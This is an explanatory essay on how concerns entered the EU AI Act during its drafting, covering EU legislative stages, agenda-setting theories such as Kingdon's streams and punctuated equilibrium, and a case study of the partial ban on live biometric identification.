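# How concerns get into a law while it is being drafted, and why some risks miss it: the EU AI Act

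## The AI Act and the stages at which an EU law can be changed

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is a European Union law that sets rules for selling and using AI in the EU. It applies in all 27 member states without needing national laws to carry it out. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it on 21 April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. Between those dates, the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which together pass EU laws, rewrote large parts of it. The Council represents the member states' governments.

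The 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, the large models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Negotiators added these rules later, and they have applied since 2 August 2025. The requirements for high-risk uses of AI were the core of the original proposal, but they still do not apply. This is partly because an amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028. The original timetable also put the GPAI rules first, with GPAI duties starting twelve months after entry into force and most of the Act after twenty-four. The Council of the European Union (2024) and Parliament justified the earlier start by the models' rapid advance and spread in recital 179 of the adopted text (recitals are the numbered explanations that precede an EU law's articles). Fines on model providers began only in August 2026, a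 year after the duties, according to the consolidated article in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*.

So a subject missing from the bill overtook the bill's main subject, while other concerns, some of them older, never got in. Procedure explains much of this, because it determines who can add new subjects to an EU law, until when, and what they must give up to do so.

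### What the Act regulates

Article 5 bans a short list of practices, including some kinds of social scoring, untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases, and AI that infers the emotions of workers or pupils for anything other than medical or safety purposes.

High-risk systems are the category below banned ones. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that already needs an outside safety check under EU law, as some medical devices do. It can also be high-risk if its use appears in Annex III, a list that covers areas such as recruitment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. A system on that list is exempt if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task, but a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. The company that puts a high-risk system on the market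 (the "provider") must manage its risks throughout its life, test it, and show before sale that it meets the requirements.

Separate transparency duties apply whether or not a system is high-risk. People should know when they are dealing with an AI system, synthetic images and text must carry a machine-readable mark, and whoever publishes a deepfake must label it.

Under the last group of rules, providers of GPAI models must document their models, inform companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most capable models have further duties because of "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risk specific to models of that capability.

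Most AI systems fall under none of these rules. In *The AI Act and the EU's digital competitiveness*, Zenner estimates that under 1% of all AI systems are banned and between 5% and 15% are high-risk. These are rough estimates from a set of slides, though Zenner is close to the legislation as an adviser to Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament.

### Models and the systems built on them

The Act defines a GPAI model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. Under Recital 98's rule of thumb, a model should count if it has at least a billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and was trained by self-supervision on a large amount of data. These criteria are broad, and Genna (2024), in *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act*, expected litigation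 over them.

A model becomes an AI system only when something more is added, such as a user interface. A GPAI system is an AI system that runs on a GPAI model and can serve many purposes. GPT-4 is a model, and ChatGPT, the chatbot that ran on it, is a GPAI system. A recruitment tool built on the same model is also an AI system, but its only purpose is recruitment, which makes it high-risk.

Zenner's slides give an example of such a chain. OpenAI supplies a model. The software company SAP turns it into a recruitment product and so becomes the provider of a high-risk system. Hamburg's city hall buys the product and uses it to hire, which makes the city a "deployer" with its own duties. The job seeker at the end of the chain has a right to complain and a right to an explanation of the decision.

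The original proposal had rules for the later links in this chain but no precise rules for the first. It sorted AI by intended purpose, meaning the use that a provider specifies in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. A model that can do almost anything has no such purpose; Zenner calls such a model "digital plasticine". Without new rules, SAP would have been responsible for the behaviour of a component it could not inspect, while OpenAI would have been responsible for very little. Genna reports the opposing view that the law should regulate only finished products on the market, not the models underneath them.

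### From proposal to publication

The Council's presidency, which rotates among governments every six months, set out the early dates in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note of 17 October 2023 to the member states' ambassadors. European Sources Online, a database on EU affairs, records most of the later dates.

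| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | Commission adopts the proposal |
| 6 December 2022 | Council adopts its position, the "general approach" |
| 14 June 2023 | Parliament adopts its position; first trilogue the same day |
| 18 July 2023 | Second trilogue |
| 2–3 October 2023 | Third trilogue |
| 24 October 2023 | Fourth trilogue |
| 6–9 December 2023 | Fifth trilogue and political agreement |
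| 2 February 2024 | Ambassadors approve the final text |
| 13 March 2024 | Parliament votes |
| 21 May 2024 | Council votes |
| 12 July 2024 | Publication |
| 1 August 2024 | Entry into force |

Only the Commission can propose an EU law. Parliament and the governments may ask for a proposal, but they cannot write it. Inside the Commission, a draft goes through public consultation, an impact assessment, a quality check by the Regulatory Scrutiny Board and a round of comments from other departments. Adding a new subject is easiest at this stage, because its supporters need to convince people in only one institution and nobody outside has taken a side yet. After that, the proposal's list of subjects stays as it is unless someone gathers the votes to add or remove one, and under the EU treaties the Council needs unanimity to amend a proposal against the Commission's will.

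They can do so in the Council or in Parliament. In the Council, a working party of 27 national officials goes through the text, ambassadors settle what the officials cannot, and ministers adopt the general approach. Any government can suggest new wording, but the wording needs the support of a large majority, and four governments can block it if their populations are large enough. In Parliament, members table amendments in committee and then vote in plenary. Seven committees had a formal role on the AI Act, two of them in the lead, so a new idea had many possible sponsors but also many people who could weaken it.

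Under their 2016 agreement on law-making, Council and Parliament also each judge whether a new impact assessment is appropriate when they amend a proposal substantially. Zenner lists the assessment as an obligation, which is a strong reading of the rules, and presents the AI Act as a case where these good-practice rules were disregarded. The prospect of a new assessment was therefore probably not much of a barrier to amending the Act.

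The Council settled its opening position before Parliament did, and the difference in timing mattered. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, six days before the Council adopted that position, known as its general approach. The chatbot's popularity surprised EU legislators in 2023, according to *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024). Parliament was still drafting its position and had six more months to react.

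### Why negotiators need a fresh mandate

Once Parliament and the Council each have a position, a few members of Parliament, the Council presidency and the Commission meet in closed talks, called trilogues, to settle one text. The October note reproduces part of the table they work from, which has columns for the Commission's proposal, Parliament's mandate, the Council's mandate and the presidency's suggested compromise. If the two mandates agree, there is little to discuss. If only one has a provision, the two sides bargain over it.

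New text that appears in neither Parliament's nor the governments' position is riskier to agree on, because a trilogue cannot pass laws. The governments and Parliament must both approve whatever the negotiators settle, and in practice they accept or reject the whole package. A presidency that agrees to something the governments have not seen may lose its majority, so it first asks them for a revised mandate. Parliament's negotiators are backed by a plenary vote and report back to their committees, and they face the same risk at the final vote.

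The negotiations of autumn 2023 show how much work this takes. In mid-October the presidency had only outlines of a possible deal on foundation models, Parliament's name for GPAI models. It asked governments for early reactions and planned to discuss the outlines with Parliament on 24 October. Officials would then draft articles for the ambassadors to approve. The drafted articles came in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a second note under the same title, dated 28 November, eight days before the final trilogue. The Council's position had an article on GPAI systems, Parliament's had one on foundation models, and the presidency merged them into wording that neither side had adopted. It then asked the governments whether they could accept the result.

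GPAI was one of twelve topics on the agenda for that last trilogue. Negotiators had little time, and even a revised mandate did not guarantee agreement. On 29 September the presidency had obtained a revised mandate on the classification of high-risk systems, but talks on that topic a few days later ended without agreement.

Both sides already had provisions on GPAI in their positions, though they disagreed about which link of the chain to regulate. The presidency could therefore present its text as a merger of the two. A concern missing from both positions would have needed a sponsor willing to open a thirteenth topic.

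### Finishing the text before the elections

The December deal was a political agreement, and officials still had to write out the full text. Genna reports that some governments disliked the result on foundation models and discussed going back to the trilogue before the ambassadors approved the text on 2 February 2024. Going back was by then the only way to add anything of substance, and it would have put the whole law at risk. After Parliament's vote on 13 March, the Council of the European Union (2024) ended the procedure by approving Parliament's version word for word.

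Lawyers who specialise in legal drafting and translation also check a text before publication. Most changes in the last months are to grammar. For example, a GPAI model is "capable to competently perform" many tasks in the version that Genna quoted in April 2024, and "capable of competently performing" them in the adopted one. But another change between those versions widened the definition of systemic risk, whether or not anyone intended it to. The quoted version required both a significant market impact due to the risk's reach "and" actual or foreseeable negative effects. The adopted text has "or" instead of "and", so either is enough.

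All of this had to be finished before the European elections of 6–9 June 2024, and Parliament's last full session before them was in late April. Under Parliament's rules, unfinished business lapses at the end of a term unless the leaders of the political groups in the new Parliament agree to continue it. The June 2023 vote did not prevent this, since it had only set a negotiating position. The European Parliament (2024) adopted its formal first-reading position on 13 March, replacing the earlier amendments. If the talks had run over, the new Parliament would probably have continued work on the file. But its members, perhaps with new negotiators, would not have been bound by earlier compromises, and the Commission's term was ending too.

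The April deadline left little room for delay. The step from political agreement to plenary vote took more than three months, so a deal in early February would already have been very tight. The deadline probably gave negotiators a reason to refuse new subjects late in the talks, but also a reason to accept imperfect wording on subjects already under discussion.

There is therefore no single deadline for getting a new concern into an EU law, but doing so gets harder at each stage. Before the proposal, its supporters have to persuade the Commission. Until the Council and Parliament adopt their positions, which can happen months apart, they need a majority in one of the two. During the trilogues, negotiators need a fresh mandate to add the concern, which is far easier to get for a new version of something already in the negotiating texts than for a new subject. After the political agreement,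 the deal has to be reopened, and after adoption, a change usually requires another law. For the AI Act, the easiest stages for adding a concern had ended by the evening of 14 June 2023, almost six months before the political agreement that most people remember as the moment the law was decided.

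## Theories of how issues reach the agenda

The stages of EU lawmaking determine when someone can still add a concern to a text, but they do not explain why lawmakers took up some concerns about AI and passed over others that would have been just as easy to add. Political scientists have studied this question since the 1970s, mostly with American examples. Two of their theories are useful for the AI Act, John Kingdon's multiple streams framework and Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones's punctuated-equilibrium theory. A rival view is that the EU's rules on AI grew by small steps, without any sudden change.

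Kingdon, Baumgartner and Jones all start from the scarcity of attention. Policymakers have limited time, information and knowledge (Cairney and Zahariadis 2016), so they cannot work through every issue. They have to decide under uncertainty, which often means choosing whom to trust. In this literature, an "agenda" is the list of subjects that policymakers are paying attention to at a given moment, and most problems never get onto it.

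### Kingdon's three streams

Kingdon set out the framework in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), based on interviews with people who worked on health and transport in and around the US federal government. The basic idea came from the "garbage can model" of decisions in organisation theory, in which problems, solutions and people move through an organisation more or less independently. Which solution gets attached to which problem depends partly on what happens to be around at the time.

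Kingdon saw three such streams in government. The problem stream contains the conditions that policymakers think they should act on, which leaves out many bad conditions. Policymakers usually notice a condition because an indicator gets worse, because of a focusing event such as a flood, or because of feedback on an existing programme. Even then, somebody has to persuade them that it is a problem for government. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe the framework as a tool for ambiguous situations, where people can see the same problem in more than one way. AI creates many such situations. For example, a face-recognition camera can be seen as a security product, a privacy violation or a European export.

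The policy stream contains solutions. Civil servants, academics, consultants and lobbyists who specialise in a field work out proposals and argue over them, often for years before any politician is interested. Kingdon called this process softening up. An idea survives if it is technically feasible, fits the specialists' values, has tolerable costs and has some chance of being accepted by decision-makers. Specialists often have a solution first and then look for a problem to attach it to.

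The politics stream consists of who holds power in government and parliament, what interest groups want, and the national mood, a widespread public feeling that politicians believe they can sense.

A policy window opens when something changes in the problem stream or the politics stream, for instance after an accident or an election. Kingdon thought that interest groups rarely open windows, because they mostly try to block or adapt proposals already under discussion. Windows close quickly. While one is open, someone has to join the three streams by presenting a ready solution as the answer to the current problem when politicians are willing to act. Kingdon called this person a policy entrepreneur, someone who invests time, energy, reputation or money in an idea. For example, road pricing was an old idea among transport specialists when London elected its first mayor, Ken Livingstone, in 2000.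 He took it up as the congestion charge and, according to Herweg, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis in *From policy theory to application*, staked his re-election on making it work.

The same three scholars reduce the framework to one hypothesis: an issue is more likely to reach the agenda if a window opens, the streams are ready and an entrepreneur promotes it. They also define when each stream is ready. The problem stream needs at least one person who has persuaded policymakers that a condition is a problem. The policy stream needs at least one proposal that has survived softening up. The politics stream needs a minister or influential member of parliament who will try to assemble a majority, though the majority need not exist yet.

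Critics object that the framework makes explanation too easy, because after a law has passed, a researcher can nearly always find an open window and someone who pushed for the change. Cairney and Zahariadis warned that it can become a "deus ex machina" that explains any outcome. In their guide, Herweg and colleagues recommend that researchers also look for windows that opened but led to no change. The AI Act is well suited to this, since lawmakers accepted some concerns and rejected others while drafting the same law.

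### The agenda window and the decision window

Kingdon dealt mainly with how issues get onto the agenda, and less with what happens once a bill exists. Herweg, Huß and Zohlnhöfer (2015), in *Straightening the three streams*, extended his framework to that later stage for parliamentary systems in general, where parties play a larger part than in the United States. A party's experts promote workable proposals inside the party, and its leaders decide which ones to push through.

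Their main change was to have the streams joined twice, first in an agenda window and then in a decision window. In the agenda window, the aim is to get a government to take up a subject, and success means that a bill appears. In the decision window, the bill already exists and the aim is to win a majority for particular wording. The two tasks often need different people. A specialist outside government can do a lot to get a subject noticed, but only someone in an elected leadership position can offer concessions and put together the votes.

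In a 2017 book on the EU's natural gas market, Herweg applied both steps to the EU, calling them "agenda coupling" and "decision coupling". She replaced some of Kingdon's concepts because no single government runs the EU. Cvetkovska (2021) used Herweg's substitutes in *Artificial intelligence on the European Commission's agenda* to study where the AI proposal came from. In this scheme, the politics stream is ready when the Commission commits itself to a policy area. The scheme leaves out the national mood, since the EU has no real public sphere and much of its business is too technical for the public to notice. A window can open whenever a new Commission takes office or publishes its yearly work programme, so advocates can predict some windows. Cvetkovska's study is a bachelor's thesis, but the timing of the AI proposal does fit the scheme. The Commission that took office in 2019 made a "Europe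 fit for the digital age" one of its priorities, and its AI proposal followed in April 2021.

The entrepreneur can change between the agenda window and the decision window, and so can the meaning of the proposal. In the 2013 reform of cohesion policy, the EU's funding for poorer regions, the Commission did the preparatory work in the agenda window. A group of member states then took over in the decision window and changed the focus of the proposals.

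Leaving out the national mood is reasonable for the stage when officials draft a proposal, but harder to defend for 2023, when members of Parliament were a year from an election and millions of their voters had started using ChatGPT. In *Explaining Digital Regulation through the Multiple Streams Framework*, Decker objects more broadly to finding an EU equivalent for each American concept. Decker argues that EU institutions share power with one another, with governments and with private rule-makers, and that developments outside Europe also affect what they do. Decker's project applies the framework to the AI Act, the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act through interviews with officials, members of Parliament, companies and civil society groups.

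Despite these objections, the split between the two windows is useful for understanding a law that took three years to negotiate, because a concern that misses the agenda window can still enter during the decision window. By then, a general warning is of little use to negotiators. They need wording that fits into the articles already under negotiation, and at least one of them has to want it included.

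### Punctuated equilibrium

In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Baumgartner and Jones showed that many US policies barely change for decades and then change a great deal in a few years. They called this pattern "punctuated equilibrium", after a theory of evolution in which species stay much the same for long periods and then change quickly.

In their explanation, top politicians can deal with only a few issues at once, so they leave the rest to specialists in committees, agencies and the industry concerned. These specialists share an understanding of what an issue is about, called a policy image. As long as most people accept that image, outsiders see little reason to interfere.

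Institutions then add friction, because rules that require large majorities or the consent of several bodies make any change difficult. Small pieces of bad news therefore lead to no correction for a long time, while the gap between the policy and the facts grows.

People who lose under the existing arrangement try to get around it by describing the issue differently and taking it to another venue, an institution that has authority over the issue but isn't run by the old specialists. The new description interests that venue, and its work draws public attention to the description, which attracts more venues. As this cycle repeats, lawmakers may replace the policy within a few years. Public attention then shifts to other issues, and a new group of specialists takes charge of the new policy.

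*Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993) uses civilian nuclear power in the United States as one of its main cases. In the 1950s, nuclear power had an image as cheap, modern energy, and a single federal agency and a single congressional committee controlled the subject. Opponents changed that image to one of danger and took their case to other committees, state regulators and the courts. By the end of the 1970s, power companies had stopped ordering new plants.

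Alexandrova Petrova (2014), in *Agenda Setting in the European Council*, gives the euro as a European example. Before the debt crisis, EU governments filtered out most warnings about national deficits. When some countries appeared to be breaking the common budget rules, governments changed the rules in 2005 to avoid a confrontation. They acted on the deficits only when the warnings became extreme. Deficits then displaced every other topic, and leaders worked out a drastic new design at special summits in the spring of 2011.

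### A statistical test

Baumgartner, Jones and others studied thousands of policy changes, because a few dramatic cases, which anyone can collect, do not prove much. If policymakers responded in proportion to many separate pieces of information, the changes from year to year should roughly follow a bell curve, with most of them small or moderate and hardly any extreme. If they instead ignore information until they overreact to it, there should be many tiny changes, few moderate ones and more very large ones than a bell curve would predict.

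Suppose a government has a record of 100 yearly changes in spending on various topics. Spending moved by 3% in 80 cases, by 10% in 12 and by 32% in 8, and half the changes of each size were increases. The standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is about 10. The table compares this invented record with a bell curve that has the same spread.

| Size of the yearly change | Invented record | Bell curve |
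|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 80 | 38 |
| 5% to 20% | 12 | 57 |
| 20% to 30% | 0 | 4 |
| Over 30% | 8 | Fewer than 1 |

Kurtosis summarises the difference in one number. It is calculated by raising each change's distance from the average to the fourth power, averaging the results, and dividing by the square of the variance. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3, and the invented record has about 8.3. Because of the fourth power, a single extreme year can dominate the result, so researchers often prefer L-kurtosis, a version less sensitive to extremes. A bell curve has an L-kurtosis of about 0.12.

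Petya Alexandrova, Marcello Carammia and Arco Timmermans ran this test on an EU institution, the European Council, in a 2012 article reprinted in Alexandrova's thesis. The European Council is the regular meeting of heads of state or government. (The Council of the EU, which negotiated the AI Act, is a different body.) After each formal meeting, the leaders publish a document called Conclusions. The researchers collected all 112 of these documents from March 1975 to December 2010, and pairs of student coders assigned more than 40,000 statements to 21 policy topics. The researchers then calculated each topic's share of the year's statements and the percentage change in that share from the year before.

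Changes in topics' shares of the text had an L-kurtosis of 0.33, well above the bell curve's value. They ranged from the disappearance of some topics to a 2,980% increase in one topic's share. When leaders gave one topic much more space, they had to take it from others, often through medium-sized cuts of 30% to 80%, which are less common in other institutions. In 1987, for example, while they were arguing over the budget, regional funds and farm spending, international affairs fell below 1% of the text. Science and technology nearly always had very little space.

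Part of the gap between the L-kurtosis values of 0.33 and 0.12 comes from measuring change in percentages. A topic that goes from one statement to ten has grown by 900%, but no topic can shrink by more than 100%, so percentage changes stretch the upper end even when nothing dramatic happens. In the published figures, a quarter of the changes were cuts of at least 49% and a quarter were rises of at least 67%. If chance alone multiplied each topic's share by some factor every year, and the logarithm of that factor followed a bell curve with the same quartiles, the L-kurtosis would already be about 0.26.

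The comparison between institutions is probably better evidence for the theory. Researchers have found that the agendas of the media and the public change most easily, followed by parliamentary hearings and questions, while laws and budgets are the hardest to change. Friction would produce this order, since changing a law takes more agreement than changing a headline. The European Council's figure is close to those for hearings in the US Congress and formal questions to ministers in the Danish parliament, as the theory would predict for a body that sets directions but does not pass laws.

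So the study shows much more about how EU leaders distribute their attention than about how EU laws change, because leaders can drop a topic from their Conclusions without ending any programme. Their habits may also have shifted. *From Summitry to EU Government*, by Carammia, Princen and Timmermans, distinguishes between leaders picking out a few subjects and routinely monitoring many, and finds a move towards routine monitoring.

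### Sudden events and fading interest

Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) examines the political effects of hurricanes, earthquakes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Birkland defines a focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or points to greater harm, affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to policymakers and the public at about the same time. A focusing event does most to put an issue on the agenda when an organised group already has proposals. In the United States, a community of scientists and engineers pressed Congress for earthquake safety measures, but the equivalent community for hurricanes was much weaker. By Birkland's definition, ChatGPT's release was at best a partial focusing event, since it was sudden and public but did no obvious damage to any particular place or group.

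Anthony Downs described how public attention fades in "Up and Down with Ecology" (1972), an essay on the American environmental movement. In his issue-attention cycle, experts know about a problem before the public cares. The public then becomes alarmed and eager to solve it quickly. People gradually realise what a solution would cost and who would have to pay, interest declines, and another issue takes its place. The institutions and programmes that governments set up while the public was enthusiastic often remain.

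### The case for small steps

Ronit Justo-Hanani's *The politics of Artificial Intelligence regulation and governance reform in the European Union* (2022) treats the EU's work on AI since 2017 as incremental reform. It combines two case-study methods. Process tracing uses documents to check whether a supposed cause was at work at each step of a decision. The congruence procedure compares the result a theory predicts with the actual result.

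Justo-Hanani tested three explanations for the reform: global economic competition, the EU's institutional structure, and the preferences of domestic actors such as national governments and firms. Justo-Hanani concluded that all three shaped the reform, from the definition of the problem to the decisions, and that they account for the main features of the outcome.

Gradual change explains the 2021 proposal well. The Commission set up an expert group in 2018, published a White Paper (a consultation document) in 2020 and proposed the law in 2021. Each step was a small move from the one before, and the process did not need a crisis. Much of the law extended the EU's existing product checks to a new kind of product.

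The article appeared before the negotiations of 2023, so it cannot settle how the rules on GPAI models came about. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for such rules, makes a similar argument about them in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (Tech Policy Press). Uuk treats the Council's position, Parliament's position and the December deal as successive steps of adaptation, while crediting ChatGPT with the urgency. An advocate has reasons to present the rules this way, because it makes them look less like a product of panic.

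Each draft of the AI Act had some basis in the one before, so the changes look small from draft to draft. But model providers went from almost no duties to a whole set of them within 32 months, which looks like a jump if you compare the first version with the last.

### What each theory predicts in the middle of a negotiation

None of these theories was made to explain the middle of a three-year negotiation, so the predictions for the AI Act that follow are interpretations of them.

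If the multiple streams framework is right, the concerns that get into a law late should be those for which specialists already had usable wording when the policy window opened, and each should have an identifiable negotiator who pushed for it. Concerns that alarm people but lack a workable proposal should miss the law. A rule that negotiators invented from scratch in a few weeks would count against the framework. So would a concern that failed despite having wording, a sponsor and an open window, unless opposition in the politics stream explains the failure.

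Hemesath (2025) argues in *The Role of Uncertainty in the Policy Process* that decision-makers facing uncertainty may fall back on general rules of thumb, such as the precautionary principle, which favours acting before harm is fully proven. A negotiator might then accept weak wording on an unfamiliar risk because doing nothing feels worse.

Punctuated-equilibrium theory predicts that lawmakers will hear about a problem for a long time without changing the text. The problem should then gain a new policy image and a new venue, soon followed by a large change and then a stable arrangement. For the AI Act, this would mean that GPAI models stayed outside the law as long as lawmakers saw it as a matter of product safety. The models would have entered the law only after someone redefined them as a source of risk in themselves and brought them before people who had not written the original scheme.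 Steady, gradual change would count against the theory, as would a large change made by the same people with the same policy image.

Nobody appears to have published a test of punctuated equilibrium on the GPAI provisions. A statistical test needs hundreds of policy changes, and the AI Act is one law. The Act's history can show whether the mechanism was at work there, but not whether EU digital policy as a whole changes in bursts. The theory is also hard to refute with a single example, because it predicts that most changes are small.

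On the incremental view, each draft should differ only modestly from the last and reuse tools already in EU law, while governments' positions should follow their economic interests and change slowly. A type of duty with no precedent in any earlier draft would count against this view, as would governments dropping a settled position within weeks.

Birkland's work implies that an event strengthens concerns with organised supporters and leaves others where they were. An event cannot have introduced a clause that was already in the draft, though it may have strengthened it. Downs's cycle implies that rules added late should get narrower as the talks go on, because companies and governments have by then worked out the costs. Rules that became stricter while public interest was falling would be evidence against the cycle.

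Several of these accounts can be true of the same clause. For example, officials may improve its wording in small steps for two years before an event gives it a majority within a month. The order of events helps to tell the accounts apart, so dates are important when comparing the cases.

### Seven facts to compare

The same seven facts are worth collecting for every concern, including those that did not get into the law. The first two, the first official mention and the first legal wording, are easy to confuse. Officials may mention a concern in a speech or report years before anyone drafts a legal sentence about it, and a long gap suggests that lack of awareness was not the obstacle. Wording should count as ready only if lawmakers could have copied it into a bill with light editing, because almost any idea has a precursor somewhere.

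| Fact | What to look for | What it helps to decide |
|---|---|---|
| First official mention | The earliest Commission, Parliament or Council document that treats the concern as something to act on | Whether lawmakers knew about it in time |
| First draft clause | The earliest legal wording in an official negotiating text | Whether the concern caught the agenda window or only the decision window |
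| Trigger | An event, report or change of government shortly before the text moved | Whether change came suddenly or without a shock |
| Ready wording | A usable definition or rule that existed before the trigger | Whether the policy stream was ready |
| Vehicle | The bill or amending law that could carry the rule, and how far it had got | Whether timing or opposition kept the concern out |
| Final text | What the adopted articles require, compared with the first clause | Whether negotiators strengthened the rule, weakened it or removed it |
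| Date of application | The day on which the duty begins to bind anyone | Whether getting into the law early also meant early protection |

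## Biometric surveillance: named early, banned in part

Live facial recognition in public places was one of the first uses of AI that Commission officials considered banning, more than a year before they proposed the AI Act. Opponents were organised and had a clear demand, and the original bill contained a partial ban. The case is therefore a fair test of how much an early start helps.

EU documents use the term "remote biometric identification" for systems in which cameras capture faces or other bodily features from a distance and software compares them with a database to find out who the people are. An airport gate that matches a traveller's face to their passport photo does not count, because it only confirms that the traveller is who they claim to be. Identification is "real-time" if the software checks people as they walk past, and "post" if police run stored footage through it later.

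### The moratorium that disappeared

In January 2020, the news site Euractiv obtained a draft of the Commission's White Paper on AI. Stolton's *EU Commission Mulls Facial Recognition Ban In AI ‘White Paper’* reported that officials were considering banning companies and public authorities from using facial recognition in public spaces for perhaps three to five years, to give themselves time to find a sound way of assessing the technology's effects. A ban would have affected a German plan to install automatic facial recognition at 134 railway stations and 14 airports, and France was working on a legal framework for its own cameras.

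The officials were less committed to a ban than the headlines suggested. According to *European Commission unveils bold European approach to AI regulation*, a briefing by the law firm Slaughter and May, the same draft included a warning that a ban might hold back the technology. Its drafters preferred to apply the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, in full. The Commission had dropped the moratorium by the time it published the White Paper on 19 February, and Statewatch's *EU backtracks on plans to ban facial recognition* records the criticism that followed.

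Instead, the Commission planned to treat remote biometric identification as high-risk in every case. It also announced a European debate on the circumstances, "if any", that might justify using it in public places. According to IAPP's *European Commission won't rule out potential ban on facial recognition technology*, 28% of respondents to the White Paper consultation supported a ban. A Commission official said all options were still open.

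### Reclaim Your Face and the 2021 proposal

In November 2020, twelve civil society groups started a campaign called Reclaim Your Face, as the American privacy organisation EPIC reported in *#ReclaimYourFace* (2020). They wanted a permanent EU ban on "biometric mass surveillance", meaning the indiscriminate or arbitrarily targeted use of biometric data. The phrase gave the technology a different policy image from the Commission's. The Commission was writing about a risky product that needed testing and supervision, while the campaign described the same cameras as a threat to free assembly and anonymity that testing could not fix.

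European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups, ran the campaign's petition as a European Citizens' Initiative. If such a petition gets a million signatures, with minimum numbers in at least seven countries, the Commission must formally explain what, if anything, it will do in response, but it does not have to propose a law. Signing opened on 17 February 2021, according to EDRi's *New ECI calls Europeans to stand together* (2021). It closed on 1 August 2022 with almost 80,000 signatures, about 8% of the million needed. Almost 30,000 of the signatures came from Germany.

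Reclaim Your Face's closing account, *Goodbye ECI, hello AI Act negotiations!* (2022), attributes the low number partly to the campaign's refusal to buy targeted advertising on social media, which all six successful initiatives had used. By then, 76 organisations from 20 member states had joined the campaign, including football supporters, a trade union federation and groups working for LGBTQ+ and Roma rights.

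The petition failed, but the campaigners won support from members of Parliament. eucrim's *Plans to Regulate AI Technology Enabling Biometric Mass Surveillance under Fire* reports that on 8 March 2021, 116 members from all parties wrote to the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, in support of the campaigners' demands. On 13 April, the press published a leaked draft of the AI Act.

Two days later, 40 members of Parliament protested in another letter, *To the European Commission* (Breyer, Alametsä, Andresen and colleagues, 2021). They pointed out that the draft banned indiscriminate surveillance only if it affected "all natural persons", which no system could do. The draft also exempted public authorities acting for public security, the usual reason governments want mass surveillance. It set conditions for biometric identification in public but did not ban it. The signatories worried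 that courts might read these conditions as a new legal basis for surveillance that the GDPR currently forbids.

The proposal that the Commission adopted on 21 April had no general ban on indiscriminate surveillance, but Article 5 banned real-time remote biometric identification by police in public places, with exceptions. In a reply to Breyer, von der Leyen (2021) wrote that the leaked document did not reflect the Commission's final position and that the law would add to data protection rules without weakening them. Lawmakers later put a similar assurance into a recital, which states that the Act does not give police a legal basis for processing personal data.

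The campaigners count the ban as their success, which is plausible, but the dates don't prove it. According to Reclaim Your Face's *61 MEPs urge the EU to ban biometric mass surveillance!* (2021), the leaked draft was from January, so officials had three months to rewrite it. The letter from the 116 members arrived in that time, but the April letters probably came too late to cause much redrafting.

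The ban also did not cover private companies or stored footage. To use an exception, a member state only had to pass a national law and have a court or an independent authority authorise each use. For emotion recognition, the Commission proposed only a duty to inform people, plus the high-risk requirements in areas such as policing and employment.

### Four positions on live police identification

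Once the bill contained a ban, governments did not try to remove it. They asked for wider exceptions, while Parliament asked for none.

| | Commission, April 2021 | Council, December 2022 | Parliament, June 2023 | Adopted Article 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may not use it | Police | Police | Anyone | Police |
| Exception for finding victims | Victims of any crime | Victims of any crime | None | Victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; missing people |
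| Exception for preventing threats | Imminent threats to life or safety; terrorist attacks | Also threats that are not imminent, and threats to health or critical infrastructure | None | Imminent threats to life or safety; genuine threats of terrorist attacks |
| Exception for finding suspects | 32 offences with a maximum sentence of at least three years | The same, plus other offences with a maximum sentence of at least five years | None | 16 offences with a maximum sentence of at least four years |

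The Council was the first to revise the draft law. In November 2021, its Slovenian presidency gave the governments a redraft that, by the presidency's own description, "slightly extended" the list of permitted purposes for live identification. It also let others use the systems on behalf of the police, and it added threats to critical infrastructure and health to those that could justify their use. Statewatch's *EU Artificial Intelligence Act* reproduces the redrafted article. A month earlier, Parliament had called for a ban on police use of biometric data that leads to mass surveillance, in a non-binding resolution quoted in ARTICLE 19's *Will you prohibit biometric mass surveillance in the AI Act* (2022).

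The new German government promised in its coalition agreement of November 2021 to rule out biometric recognition in public. A year later, the Council still adopted its wider exceptions unanimously. In Parliament, the campaigners won over both lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, in May 2022. In June 2023, the plenary approved a ban without exceptions for any user or purpose.

On 17 October 2023, the presidency of the Council of the European Union sent the ambassadors a note proposing a package deal that it hoped would bridge the gap. Parliament would give up some of the bans it had added, and the practices concerned would become high-risk. In return, governments would accept narrower exceptions for live identification than the Commission had proposed in 2021, with more safeguards.

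The exception for victims would narrow to abduction, human trafficking and the sexual exploitation of women and children. The governments would return to the Commission's wording on threats and include critical infrastructure only in cases of serious disturbance, such as a loss of water or energy supply that harms many people. The list of offences for which police could search for a suspect would fall from 32 to 16. The original 32 came from the European Arrest Warrant, a system for surrendering suspects between member states, and so included many crimes that have little to do with public safety.

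The presidency also offered several possible safeguards. Only a court could approve use of the systems, the police would have to notify a supervisory authority, and governments would report, perhaps twice a year, on how many people were on watch lists and how often the systems made mistakes. The Commission would check national laws and could act against governments that abused the exceptions.

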